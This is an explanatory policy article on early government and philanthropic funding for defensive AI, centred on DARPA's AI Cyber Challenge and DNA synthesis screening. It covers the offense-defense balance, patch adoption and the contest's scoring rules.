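# Early public and philanthropic funding for defensive AI, from the AI Cyber Challenge to DNA synthesis screening

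## Software flaws, DNA orders and what it means to fund defense

Since 2023, governments, foundations and AI companies have funded artificial intelligence meant to help defenders. Two kinds of tool stand out. One finds and repairs software flaws that intruders could exploit. The other checks orders for synthetic DNA before a company makes it, to keep the makings of dangerous viruses away from people who would misuse them. The best documented program is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a prize competition that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H.

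The worry behind the spending is that a tool that helps defenders find a flaw will also help attackers find it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes growing evidence that malicious groups, some of them linked to states, use AI in real cyberattacks, though much of that evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses. This raises the questions of whether the funding changes the balance between attackers and defenders, and how anyone could tell. A good tool makes computers safer only after several further steps, and most of the difficulty is in those steps.

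### From a flaw to a repaired computer

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something harmful. In December 2025 the developers of React, a free library for building web pages, announced a typical one. A single malicious web request could hang a server by sending it into an endless loop. React (2025) rated the severity 7.5, which counts as high.

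Protecting users from a flaw like this takes several steps. Someone has to find it, as outside security researchers did here. Someone then has to confirm it, usually with a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. Confirming a flaw also takes judgment, because an input can cause an error without exposing a security problem. The developers of Apache POI, a library for handling office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so under the project's own rules an input that merely causes an error is not a security flaw. Woeste gives this example in *Hack to the Future*, which reports that after AIxCC some of the competitors' discoveries turned out to be real bugs that the projects' developers had no reason to treat as security problems.

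The finder normally reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person (often unpaid) who looks after an open-source project and decides which changes enter it. Publication normally waits until a fix is ready or a set delay has passed. Security people call this coordinated disclosure. The *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that knowledge of a flaw favors attackers until users have a remedy. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a US center that has coordinated such reports since 1988.

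The maintainer then writes, tests and releases a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Finally, whoever runs the software installs the new version. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out who does what at each stage, and two points in its table matter for funders. The recipient of a report has to validate it, so a false alarm takes up the maintainer's time but hardly any of the finder's. Only the party running the software has a task at the last stage, so a funder who pays for a patch still depends on others, such as a hospital's IT department, to install it.

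Sometimes the department has to apply it twice. React's first fix for the endless loop was incomplete, and the developers had to publish another.

An attack can succeed at any point before that last step. A flaw is a zero-day while the people responsible for the software do not know of it or have no patch for it. Once a patch exists, anyone who has not installed it is still at risk. In the same month, a worse React flaw came to light that let outsiders run their own code on a server. The Bangladeshi government's incident response team told operators to treat every public-facing application that used the affected component as at risk until they had upgraded it. Its notice, BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), advised those who could not upgrade at once to filter incoming traffic as a stopgap.

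Analysts use the time-to-exploit, the time between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack, to measure how often attackers get there first. It is negative when the attack comes first. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the flaw entered CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because a careful attacker leaves no evidence. On this count, about seven in ten were already public when the first known attack came, so the failure occurred after someone had found and published them.

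Much of the work of finding software flaws has been automated for years. Fuzzing tests a program with a very large number of unusual inputs to see which make it fail, and it works best when the failure is obvious, such as a crash. Language models add some ability to read the code. They can suggest where a flaw lies, write the test programs that a fuzzer needs, and draft a proof that the flaw exists and a patch to fix it. Software that finds, confirms and repairs vulnerabilities without human help is called a cyber reasoning system, and AIxCC was a contest between such systems.

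### Who looks after open-source software

DARPA's contest used open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change without paying. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) cites estimates that over 96% of codebases contain open-source software and that it makes up 70 to 90% of a typical software stack. One of the paper's cases is curl, a data transfer tool with over twenty billion installations, including in cars, routers, printers and medical devices. Firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, according to a Harvard and Toronto study reported by The Stack.

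Very little of that value goes back to the people who maintain the code. Because the code is free, each company that relies on it can leave the upkeep to others, and most do, which economists call free riding. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% of the maintainers surveyed by the company Tidelift were unpaid hobbyists. The 2021 flaw in log4j, a small component used in a vast range of products, and the backdoor discovered in 2024 in another component, XZ Utils, pushed governments to act.

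Tidelift's survey of 400 open source maintainers suggests that paying them would help, since paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow critical security and maintenance practices. The gaps on the most common practices were smaller. According to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, 76% of paid maintainers used two-factor authentication, compared with 68% of unpaid ones, and 70% provided fixes and recommendations for vulnerabilities, compared with 54%. Tidelift sells a service for paying maintainers, and the projects that attract money may have been well run to begin with. The survey is therefore weak evidence that pay causes good practice, though it is better evidence of how much of the work depends on volunteers.

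AI worsens the shortage of maintainers' time before it eases it. A plausible vulnerability report can require a maintainer to work out how unfamiliar code behaves, determine whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions are affected and coordinate a release. Pesoli and colleagues point out that language models make such reports easy to produce without giving maintainers more time to read them.

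### Why DNA orders are a point of control

DNA synthesis companies make physical DNA from sequences that customers design on a computer and send in. Nearly all of this trade is for ordinary research, but a virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and someone with the right fragments and skills can assemble one without a natural sample. Microbiologists did this with poliovirus in 2002. The synthesis cost $300,000 then, and the materials would cost under $1,000 now, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before making the DNA. Unlike a pipette supplier, a synthesis company can see from an order both who the customer is and what genetic material they want. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, about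 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union, so there are few to monitor.

The economics of DNA screening resemble those of open-source software. A company that screens orders pays for the checks, while everyone benefits from the lower chance of a pandemic. IFP adds that no one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so companies see little risk in not screening. In both fields, the people best placed to provide protection gain little from doing so, which is the usual argument for outside funding.

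### Ways of paying for defense

Funders have used several instruments, and they buy different things. A prize pays for results after they are achieved, so competitors bear the risk of failure. At the end of AIxCC, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Finalists also received model credits, which let them use a company's AI models without charge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, split equally among seven teams, so each team received $150,000 in total. Credits are more useful to a team whose main expense is computing than to a maintainer who is short of spare time.

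A research grant pays in advance for work that the applicant proposes. The US National Science Foundation's Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems program makes such grants to organizations that create and maintain open-source infrastructure. The program is not specific to AI, but *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues for extending this approach to the software that runs open AI models. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses a similar arrangement, contracts for agreed maintenance work, which start at €50,000 and run for six to 24 months. In *Building a Method*, Domenech Burin (2026) puts the total since 2022 at €39 million for more than 110 projects.

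Philanthropic core funding pays an organization's salaries and running costs without tying the money to one project. It suits tools that need maintenance long after they are built. The closest example here is in DNA security, where IFP points to free, philanthropically funded tools for screening sequences and checking customers. IFP's guide is itself partly a funder's document, which is relevant when judging its case for more spending. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say they published the guide as a strategy for the field of DNA security.

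A purchasing rule needs no new money for the screening tool, because the government attaches a condition to funds it already hands out. Under a policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a gap in the policy, which is that privately funded buyers can still buy from any supplier. A purchasing rule creates demand for screening, whereas a prize can produce an excellent tool that no company has a reason to run.

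### What would count as success

The offense-defense balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. A tool that makes finding flaws ten times cheaper for both sides need not change that balance. Because attackers choose their route, defensive spending raises their costs only when it makes the cheapest remaining route more expensive. Pesoli and colleagues give the example of an attacker trying to get into a package registry, a site that distributes open-source code. Buying a stolen password or deceiving a maintainer may be cheaper and more reliable than using a zero-day, and repairing a flaw makes no difference to an attacker who does that. Similarly, someone seeking a dangerous DNA sequence will look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

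Additionality is the part of a program's results that would not have happened without its money. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for work on curl that resolved 122 known bugs, but curl's developers might have fixed some of them anyway, and only the rest count as additional. Nobody can observe the same project both with and without the funding, which is why Domenech Burin treats attribution as a separate problem from counting what changed. AIxCC provides one clear example of a flaw that would have been fixed anyway. The competing systems found 18 real flaws in the final besides the ones the organizers had planted, and the maintainers had independently found and patched one of the 18 in the meantime.

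A program can show three distinct results, which announcements tend to conflate.

The easiest claim to support is that a tool works in a test. In the AIxCC final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, a solid result for software under contest conditions.

It is harder to show that defenders use the tool, meaning that maintainers run it or accept its patches, and that users then install them. Woeste reports that after the contest, the team behind one system, FuzzingBrain, ran it on open-source projects at large, and that 36 of the flaws it found now have patches in the projects' own code. This goes well beyond a test, but it doesn't show how many maintainers would run the system themselves or how many users have the patched versions.

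It is hardest to show that attacks have become more difficult. IFP gives the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars, which some American cities adopted in the 1980s and 1990s. Fewer than 2% of cars carried one, yet thefts fell sharply, presumably because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. The example is persuasive because it counts thefts rather than transmitters sold, which would have shown only that people bought them. Software has no measure that clear. Domenech Burin warns that a rise in disclosed flaws can mean either that a project has become less safe or that someone has started looking for them. Pesoli and colleagues add that the most valuable flaws are often used in attacks that never enter the public record.

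## The argument for funding defense first, and the conditions it needs

The argument for funding defense first grew out of doubts about bans. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to fully enforce a ban. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a weapon that copies itself, one breach could be fatal. Governments have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological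 weapons for as long as possible.

He wanted defenses in place before many independent powers had the means of attack, because a technology that many people share is very hard to contain. He also pointed out that a development that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security, unless it puts a responsible country further ahead. A program that finds software flaws seems to help both equally, so anyone who wants to fund one as a defense needs to explain how it would improve security.

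Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. Their precedent was low-emission energy, which shows that the timing of one technology can limit the damage from another. To use timing this way, a funder has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. The paper finds only that both are sometimes possible. Later versions also softened the label. The first version called the idea a principle, a later revision called it a consideration, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the original name.

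The popular form of the argument comes from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration (the d can also stand for decentralization or differential). He was responding to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen argued for trusting technology and markets. Buterin agrees that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm, and he is uneasy about slowing anything down. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead technology in the right directions. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research. Nielsen (2024) describes the task as aligning the institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological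 development.

Speeding up defenses is especially appealing in software, where bans work badly. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, reviews past bans in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Bans tend to work when the equipment is large, costly and visible, or when few people want the technology. They tend to fail when small groups can make it cheaply and out of sight, as the US government found when it tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Attack software is much like encryption in this respect. DNA synthesis is easier to police because it has few suppliers.

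The argument for funding defense first depends on four premises: markets alone supply too little defense, funding can produce the missing tools, defenders will use those tools, and the tools help defenders more than they help attackers.

### The gap in private spending

Cybersecurity does not look neglected. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a forecast that spending on it would reach $213 billion in 2025, and some large technology companies pay staff to look for flaws in other companies' products. They also concede that firms that spent little may have judged their risk correctly, because skilled attackers were scarce and most companies were not worth their time.

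But a firm making this judgment counts only its own losses. In 2017 intruders took records on about 148 million Americans from the credit reporting agency Equifax. The company later paid at least $380 million in compensation, less than $3 a record. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, set off panic buying of gasoline across the American South. Outsiders bear much of the loss in such cases, so firms underspend on security, as DNA suppliers do on screening.

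This is the best supported of the premises, but it does not show that a subsidy is the right remedy, because making firms pay for the harm they cause would narrow the same gap. The premise is also weaker for AI tools than for security in general. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models better at writing code, and defenders benefit from that without any grant, so it is harder to tell what a grant added.

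### Choosing what to pay for

Money can redirect research, at least in some fields. In a 2012 model of clean and dirty technologies, the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors showed that temporary subsidies and taxes can permanently shift innovation toward clean technologies if they are close enough substitutes for dirty ones. Solar power is the usual real-world example. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, according to Sandberg, so buyers of expensive early panels helped make later ones cheap. He warns against using the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program as precedents, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

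Knowing which research to fund is harder. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet researcher, worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation in designing the stealth bomber. A foundation can make the same kind of mistake about a software tool.

Sandberg answers that prediction is easier when the tool acts directly on the problem, when people can agree on whether it worked, and when it improves an existing technology. He gives better screening of DNA orders as an example of the approach. Patching also meets these standards fairly well, since a patch removes a known flaw and a test can show that the flaw is gone. Flaw-finding meets them less well because its output is equally useful to an attacker, so its effect on security depends on who gets it and what they do next.

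Sandberg counts it as an advantage that funders do not all have to agree. If nine foundations wrongly reject a good defensive project, the tenth can still pay for it. This is dangerous when the project is a bad idea, because a single foundation that misjudges it can fund it. When a tool has both defensive and offensive uses, nobody can be sure in advance whether funding it is a good idea.

### Organizations that are slow to install fixes

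The most serious practical objection concerns adoption. Murphy and Stone argue that people who discuss AI and security usually have well-run technology companies in mind, whereas most firms are what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

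A better tool for finding flaws would have made no difference in the 2017 Equifax breach, because everyone concerned already knew about the flaw. It was in Apache Struts, an open-source component for building web applications, and the component's developers announced it on March 6. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed an old web application. The attack began on May 13, and Equifax took 76 days to notice it. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not followed the advice. Also in 2017, the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

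Murphy and Stone expect AI to make such delays more dangerous, because attackers will need less skill and less time for each target, and obscurity will no longer protect firms. In August 2025, they did not think that most systems were exposed because developers were slow to write patches. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that developers met its repair deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it told them about. Volunteer maintainers may meet such deadlines less often, because they have less time than the large companies that Project Zero often deals with.

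Making a safety measure compulsory does not guarantee that it will be used properly either. In the 1960s the US government required electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Sandberg notes that resentment in the military delayed their use for years, and that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

One reply is that slow organizations get much of their software from fast ones. Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine, and the flaw was fixed before the faulty version reached users, who had to do nothing. Work on widely shared code can therefore protect a hospital that would never run a security tool of its own. This helps less with flaws in software already in use. After Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, websites could update quickly, but users of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products.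 Where a manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never came.

AI could also help install updates. A tool that kept an accurate inventory might well have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, and fitting such a tool to each one takes staff and money, which these organizations lack. The objection still leaves a case for funding defense, but for less glamorous work than finding flaws, such as keeping inventories, automating updates and hiring people to install them.

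### A tool for both sides

Even if defenders use the new tools, attackers can use them too. A published patch also helps attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. Turning that clue into a working attack used to take considerable skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors did it for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024), the public description of each flaw and the project's history of changes.

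Defenders also have advantages, since they choose what code to run, can test it before release, and can watch their own networks. Murphy and Stone expect these advantages to make a difference in the long run, as AI helps write and check new code, but most of the code now in use was written without it. They also summarize a 2025 analysis by Andrew Lohn, a security researcher, which reaches a mixed conclusion. Lohn thinks AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, and may speed up the discovery of flaws, but it may also help defenders design systems with fewer flaws.

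A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, objects that technologies have no built-in tendency to favor one side. Antiballistic missiles are purely defensive, yet they can make war more likely if a country that trusts its defenses becomes more willing to strike first. The post argues that peace comes from diplomacy rather than invention, though it still considers some defensive acceleration very promising, especially in biotechnology. The missile example is a weak objection to software patching, because a hospital that repairs its software doesn't threaten anyone.

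Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both gain more of the same capability, roughly as they would from a shared AI tool. Earlier definitions often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the attacker would need $6 million against $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change with the amounts spent. A wall along half a border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because an attacker can walk around it. Doubling both budgets could therefore favor the defender if the extra money is enough to finish the wall.

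Their model of zero-days works the same way. A system has a fixed number of flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds one that the defender has missed. In a system with 100 flaws, the attacker can expect nine zero-days if each side finds ten flaws, 25 if each finds 50, and nine again if each finds 90. Once both have found every flaw, there are no zero-days left. Growth in both sides' capability therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

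Defenders may not reach the favorable stage. They would have to find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense ever reaches that stage, because the defending missiles would interfere with one another before they could block every approach.

### What a repaired flaw is worth

The expected number of zero-days understates the defender's problem, because an intruder often needs only one. A small calculation shows how much this matters.

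Let N be the number of flaws in a system, p the chance that an attacker finds any given flaw, and q the share of flaws that defenders repair first. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and defenders have not repaired it. If those two events are independent, the probability is p(1 − q). The chance of getting nothing from that flaw is 1 − p(1 − q), and the chance of getting nothing from all N flaws is that number raised to the power N. The chance that the attacker finds at least one usable flaw is therefore:

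1 − (1 − p(1 − q))^N

For a system with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share repaired first (q) | Attacker finds 5% of flaws (p = 0.05) | Attacker finds 20% of flaws (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 39% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% |

Against the weaker attacker, repairing the first 50 flaws lowers the risk by only seven percentage points. Repairing 40 more lowers it to 39%, and repairing another nine lowers it to 5%. Most of the reduction comes from the later repairs, which makes a program hard to evaluate. One that pays for half the repairs may have no visible effect on intrusions and still be a necessary step toward a large reduction.

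The right-hand column gives the risk if the same AI tools also make the attacker four times better at finding flaws. At 90% repair, the risk rises from 39% to 87%. For a given number of flaws, the risk depends only on p multiplied by 1 − q, so the defender can offset a fourfold improvement only by cutting the unrepaired share to a quarter of its previous level. Here, that means repairing 97.5% of the flaws to bring the risk back to 39%. More attackers have much the same effect as better ones. Four independent attackers who each find 5% of flaws have a 19% chance between them of finding any particular flaw.

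Slow installation lowers q, since a patch counts only once it is installed. Suppose developers repair 90% of the flaws and a hospital installs two-thirds of the patches. For that hospital q is 60%, and the weaker attacker's chance of success rises from 39% to 87%, the same increase that a fourfold improvement in the attacker's tools would produce. The real increase is probably larger, because attackers can use the published patches to find the flaws.

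The number of flaws also matters, and it isn't fixed. If AI leads companies to run twice as much software, with 200 flaws instead of 100, the 39% rises to 63% even though defenders still repair nine flaws in ten.

Partial repair works better when an attack needs several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If the weaker attacker needs any four usable flaws, repairing half of the 100 lowers its chance of success from about 74% to about 24%. Defenders can create this condition by building systems in which a single flaw gives an intruder little access. Funding such designs makes spending on repairs more effective.

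Gaps in coverage matter more for DNA orders, because a buyer can search for a supplier that doesn't screen instead of finding one by luck. If 90% of 200 suppliers screen their orders, 20 do not, and a determined buyer needs only one of them. Incomplete screening mainly deters buyers who can't tell which suppliers screen, just as LoJack, a hidden car tracker, deters thieves because they can't tell which cars have it.

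### When both sides find the same flaws

All these figures assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe start from the same assumption but suggest that highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people using their own varied methods. This overlap seems likely if both sides use the same AI model. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap would favor the defender.

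Suppose defenders have repaired 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker's tools find 20. If the two sides find flaws independently, about two of those 20 will be among the ten still open. If both sides run the same model in similar ways, all 20 may be flaws that defenders have already repaired, which would leave the attacker with nothing to exploit. Partial overlap also helps. If the attacker finds 20% of all flaws but only 5% of the ones defenders missed, the risk drops from 87% back to 39%.

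Older evidence suggests that attackers and defenders find few of the same flaws. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so looking for flaws does little to disarm them. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study they knew of, published by the research organization RAND in 2017, supported that claim without settling it. Both the argument and the study predate language models that can find flaws. In AIxCC, maintainers had independently found only one of the 18 real flaws that the AI systems found. This small sample compares AI systems with people over a short period, whereas the model depends on the overlap between what attackers' AI and defenders' AI find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested collecting data on how often automated tools find the same flaws.

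Overlap helps defenders only if they repair what they find. Suppose a widely available model can find 30 of the 100 flaws, and defenders have found all 30 but repaired only 20. Attackers who run the same model will find the other ten almost at once, so the chance that they find any given one of those ten is close to 100%, not 5% or 20%. A funder who expects heavy overlap should therefore pay for repairing flaws and installing the fixes before paying for more discovery, and should try to get new models to defenders before attackers have them.

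## The first programs of 2023 and 2024 and the rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Three programs that began in 2023 funded different kinds of defense. DARPA offered prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws, OpenAI offered small grants for security research, and a group of AI companies and donors paid for research on the safety of AI models.

| Program | Funder | Start | Sum | Instrument | Stated aim |
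|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) | DARPA, with ARPA-H | August 2023 | $29.5 million | Prizes | Find and repair flaws in critical software automatically |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program | OpenAI | 2023 | $1 million at first | Grants in steps of $10,000, as money or model credits | Let defenders benefit first from new AI abilities |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Research grants | Responsible development and independent testing of advanced models |

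Government programs followed in 2024, among them ARPA-H's UPGRADE program for hospitals and the UK's first AI security grants.

The AI Safety Fund only partly belongs in this group. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes support for research that makes advanced models less dangerous, and the first round of grants went only to work on models already in use. Defenders can learn from such research what to prepare for, but it doesn't give them a tool. The Forum is an industry body founded by the four companies in the table. It has announced two groups of grantees and chose the second from over 100 proposals.

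By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications to its grant program and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). If the original $1 million covered all 28, the average grant was about $36,000. OpenAI ruled out offensive projects, but the line between offense and defense is hard to draw. One of the eight recipients described in its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) is an MIT group that studies how AI agents perform in practice hacking contests. Three others worked on protecting AI models, and only one, at Boston University, worked on getting language models to find and fix flaws in code. OpenAI describes these projects but does not say how many flaws they fixed. According to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits through the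 same program in April 2026. One of the first recipients was Trail of Bits, a security company that had reached the AIxCC final.

DARPA has published far more about AIxCC, including the rules, the results and competitors' code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had access to the organizers' database and talked to all the finalists. Some of these researchers competed in the contest or helped to run it, so they know it well but are not neutral.

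### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA had run a similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge. In its final in August 2016, seven automated systems played capture the flag against each other for more than eight hours. In this hacking exercise, each side protects its own programs while looking for weaknesses in its opponents' (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize and an invitation to play against human experts the same weekend. Mike Walker, who managed the challenge, said that any place but last against the human experts would be shocking.

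AIxCC kept the 2016 contest's rule that systems must work without human help, but changed most of the other rules. In 2016 the organizers wrote the software for the event, and the systems had to work on binaries, the compiled form of a program, which people can hardly read. AIxCC used the source code of real open-source projects written in C and Java. It also gave competitors access to large language models, which the 2016 teams did not have. It dropped attacks on opponents, so teams earned points only for finding and repairing flaws and for making sense of reports about them.

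The switch to real software made the contest more useful to outsiders, because repairing a program that exists only in a contest protects nobody. A system that can repair flaws in curl or the Linux kernel may be able to do the same for the next version, and it may also find flaws that the organizers did not plant.

The contest used real, public code, so a language model may have seen its old flaws in training. The organizers therefore wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on past ones without copying them. For the final, they also forbade teams to compare the contest code with the public original, since the differences would have revealed the planted flaws.

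### Prizes, credits and a duty to publish the code

The prize money grew before the contest began. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) put it at $18.5 million, which matches the original plan of five semifinal prizes of $2 million each and $8.5 million for the top three in the final. In December 2023 DARPA added $4 million to raise the number of semifinal prizes to seven, and replaced a planned research program for small businesses with seven prizes of $1 million each, according to its *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). These changes brought the total to $29.5 million, the figure DARPA gives. Woeste gives $30.5 million without accounting for the extra million. DARPA's later offer of $1.4 million for using the systems on real software doesn't explain the difference, because it would bring the total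 to $30.9 million.

The small-business prizes worked much like grants, because DARPA awarded them for written plans. Judges scored the plans on criteria that included the feasibility of the idea, the soundness of the technical approach and how the company meant to release its code (DARPA, 2024). Four of the seven winners reached the final, as did three of the roughly 35 other entrants, including Team Atlanta, which later won the whole contest.

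Those figures do not prove that the early money helped. The judges had picked the seven companies because they looked strong, and some of them would probably have qualified anyway. Shellphish, for instance, had already come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

Donated model credits came to $5,000 per team for the semifinal and $1.05 million in total for the final, much less than the prizes. DARPA paid for the cloud computing, providing up to $100,000 per finalist for development and more for the final itself.

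To accept their prizes and compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their systems afterward as open-source software. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), this requirement covered any AI model a team had trained for the contest, but not the training data. A security company would normally keep such a system secret and sell access to it, so this requirement is a large part of what the public got for its money.

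Attackers can use the published code too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the designs could help people build malicious tools, but respond that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. The repair function helps only if someone uses it, so only the attacker benefits when an attacker runs the system on a project and its maintainers don't.

### What the final asked the systems to do

The scoring rules of the AI Cyber Challenge determined what kind of defense DARPA got, because DARPA awarded prizes based on points and had no way to pay for safer hospitals directly.

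In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours with $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. The organizers modeled the tasks on events in an open-source project. A full scan simulated the release of a new version, and a system had 12 hours to search all the code. A delta scan simulated a change to the code, and a system had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed.

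Each scored challenge came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed data into part of the software. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness produced a crash that the organizers could reproduce. This rule made automatic scoring possible, but it limited the kinds of flaws that could score. For example, a flaw that let strangers read private records would not count unless a tool in the test set-up turned it into a detectable failure.

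A system could earn points in four ways:

| Task | What the system submits | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the code that removes the flaw | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a scanner's report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement of which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

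The assessment task requires systems to judge whether reports from code scanners are correct. These scanners look for suspicious patterns without running the program, and much of what they report is harmless. During the final, the organizers sent out 13 reports in the style of such a scanner, five of which were wrong.

The organizers applied each patch to the original code, built the program and ran tests to see whether it still worked. They then tried every input that any team or the organizers had found that triggered the flaw the patch was meant to fix. If any of those inputs still crashed the program, the patch failed.

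The rules also banned what DARPA calls Superman defenses, unrealistic changes that hide a problem. One such change would delete every instruction that releases memory to stop a program from releasing the same piece twice, which can let an attacker in. Nobody would want to run the resulting program. Subtler bad patches are harder to catch, such as one that stops an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the mistake that caused it.

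Bundles matter because a maintainer who receives a crash, a patch and a scanner warning has to work out whether they describe one problem or three. A correct bundle earned extra points equal to half the value of its proof and patch, plus up to three points for linking them to a scanner report. Zhang and colleagues give the largest possible loss for a wrong bundle as seven points, but under DARPA's formula a wrong link cancels the three-point bonus, which would limit the loss to four.

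### Speed and accuracy

The first three tasks lost value as time passed. The organizers multiplied the full points for a submission by a factor τ:

τ = 0.5 + (time left ÷ (2 × total time))

An instant submission therefore earned full points, and one at the deadline earned half. For an assessment, the clock started when the scanner's report arrived. A patch lost a quarter of a point per hour in a full scan and half a point per hour in a delta scan. This penalty was mild enough that a team could spend another hour testing a patch without losing much.

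DARPA had reason to care about speed. Its semifinal guide cites a 2021 estimate that critical flaws took an average of 205 days to fix. However, writing a patch a few hours faster makes little difference if the maintainer needs a week to review it and a hospital needs two months to install it. Speed matters more in a delta scan, because a flaw caught before release never reaches users.

The organizers also penalized wrong submissions. They took the share of a team's submissions in a challenge that were accurate, r, and multiplied the team's points for that challenge by:

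1 − (1 − r)^4

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score. At 50% it lost 6%, at 40% it lost 13%, and at 10% it lost about two-thirds. As the organizers wanted, the curve discouraged teams from submitting large numbers of guesses but left them room to experiment.

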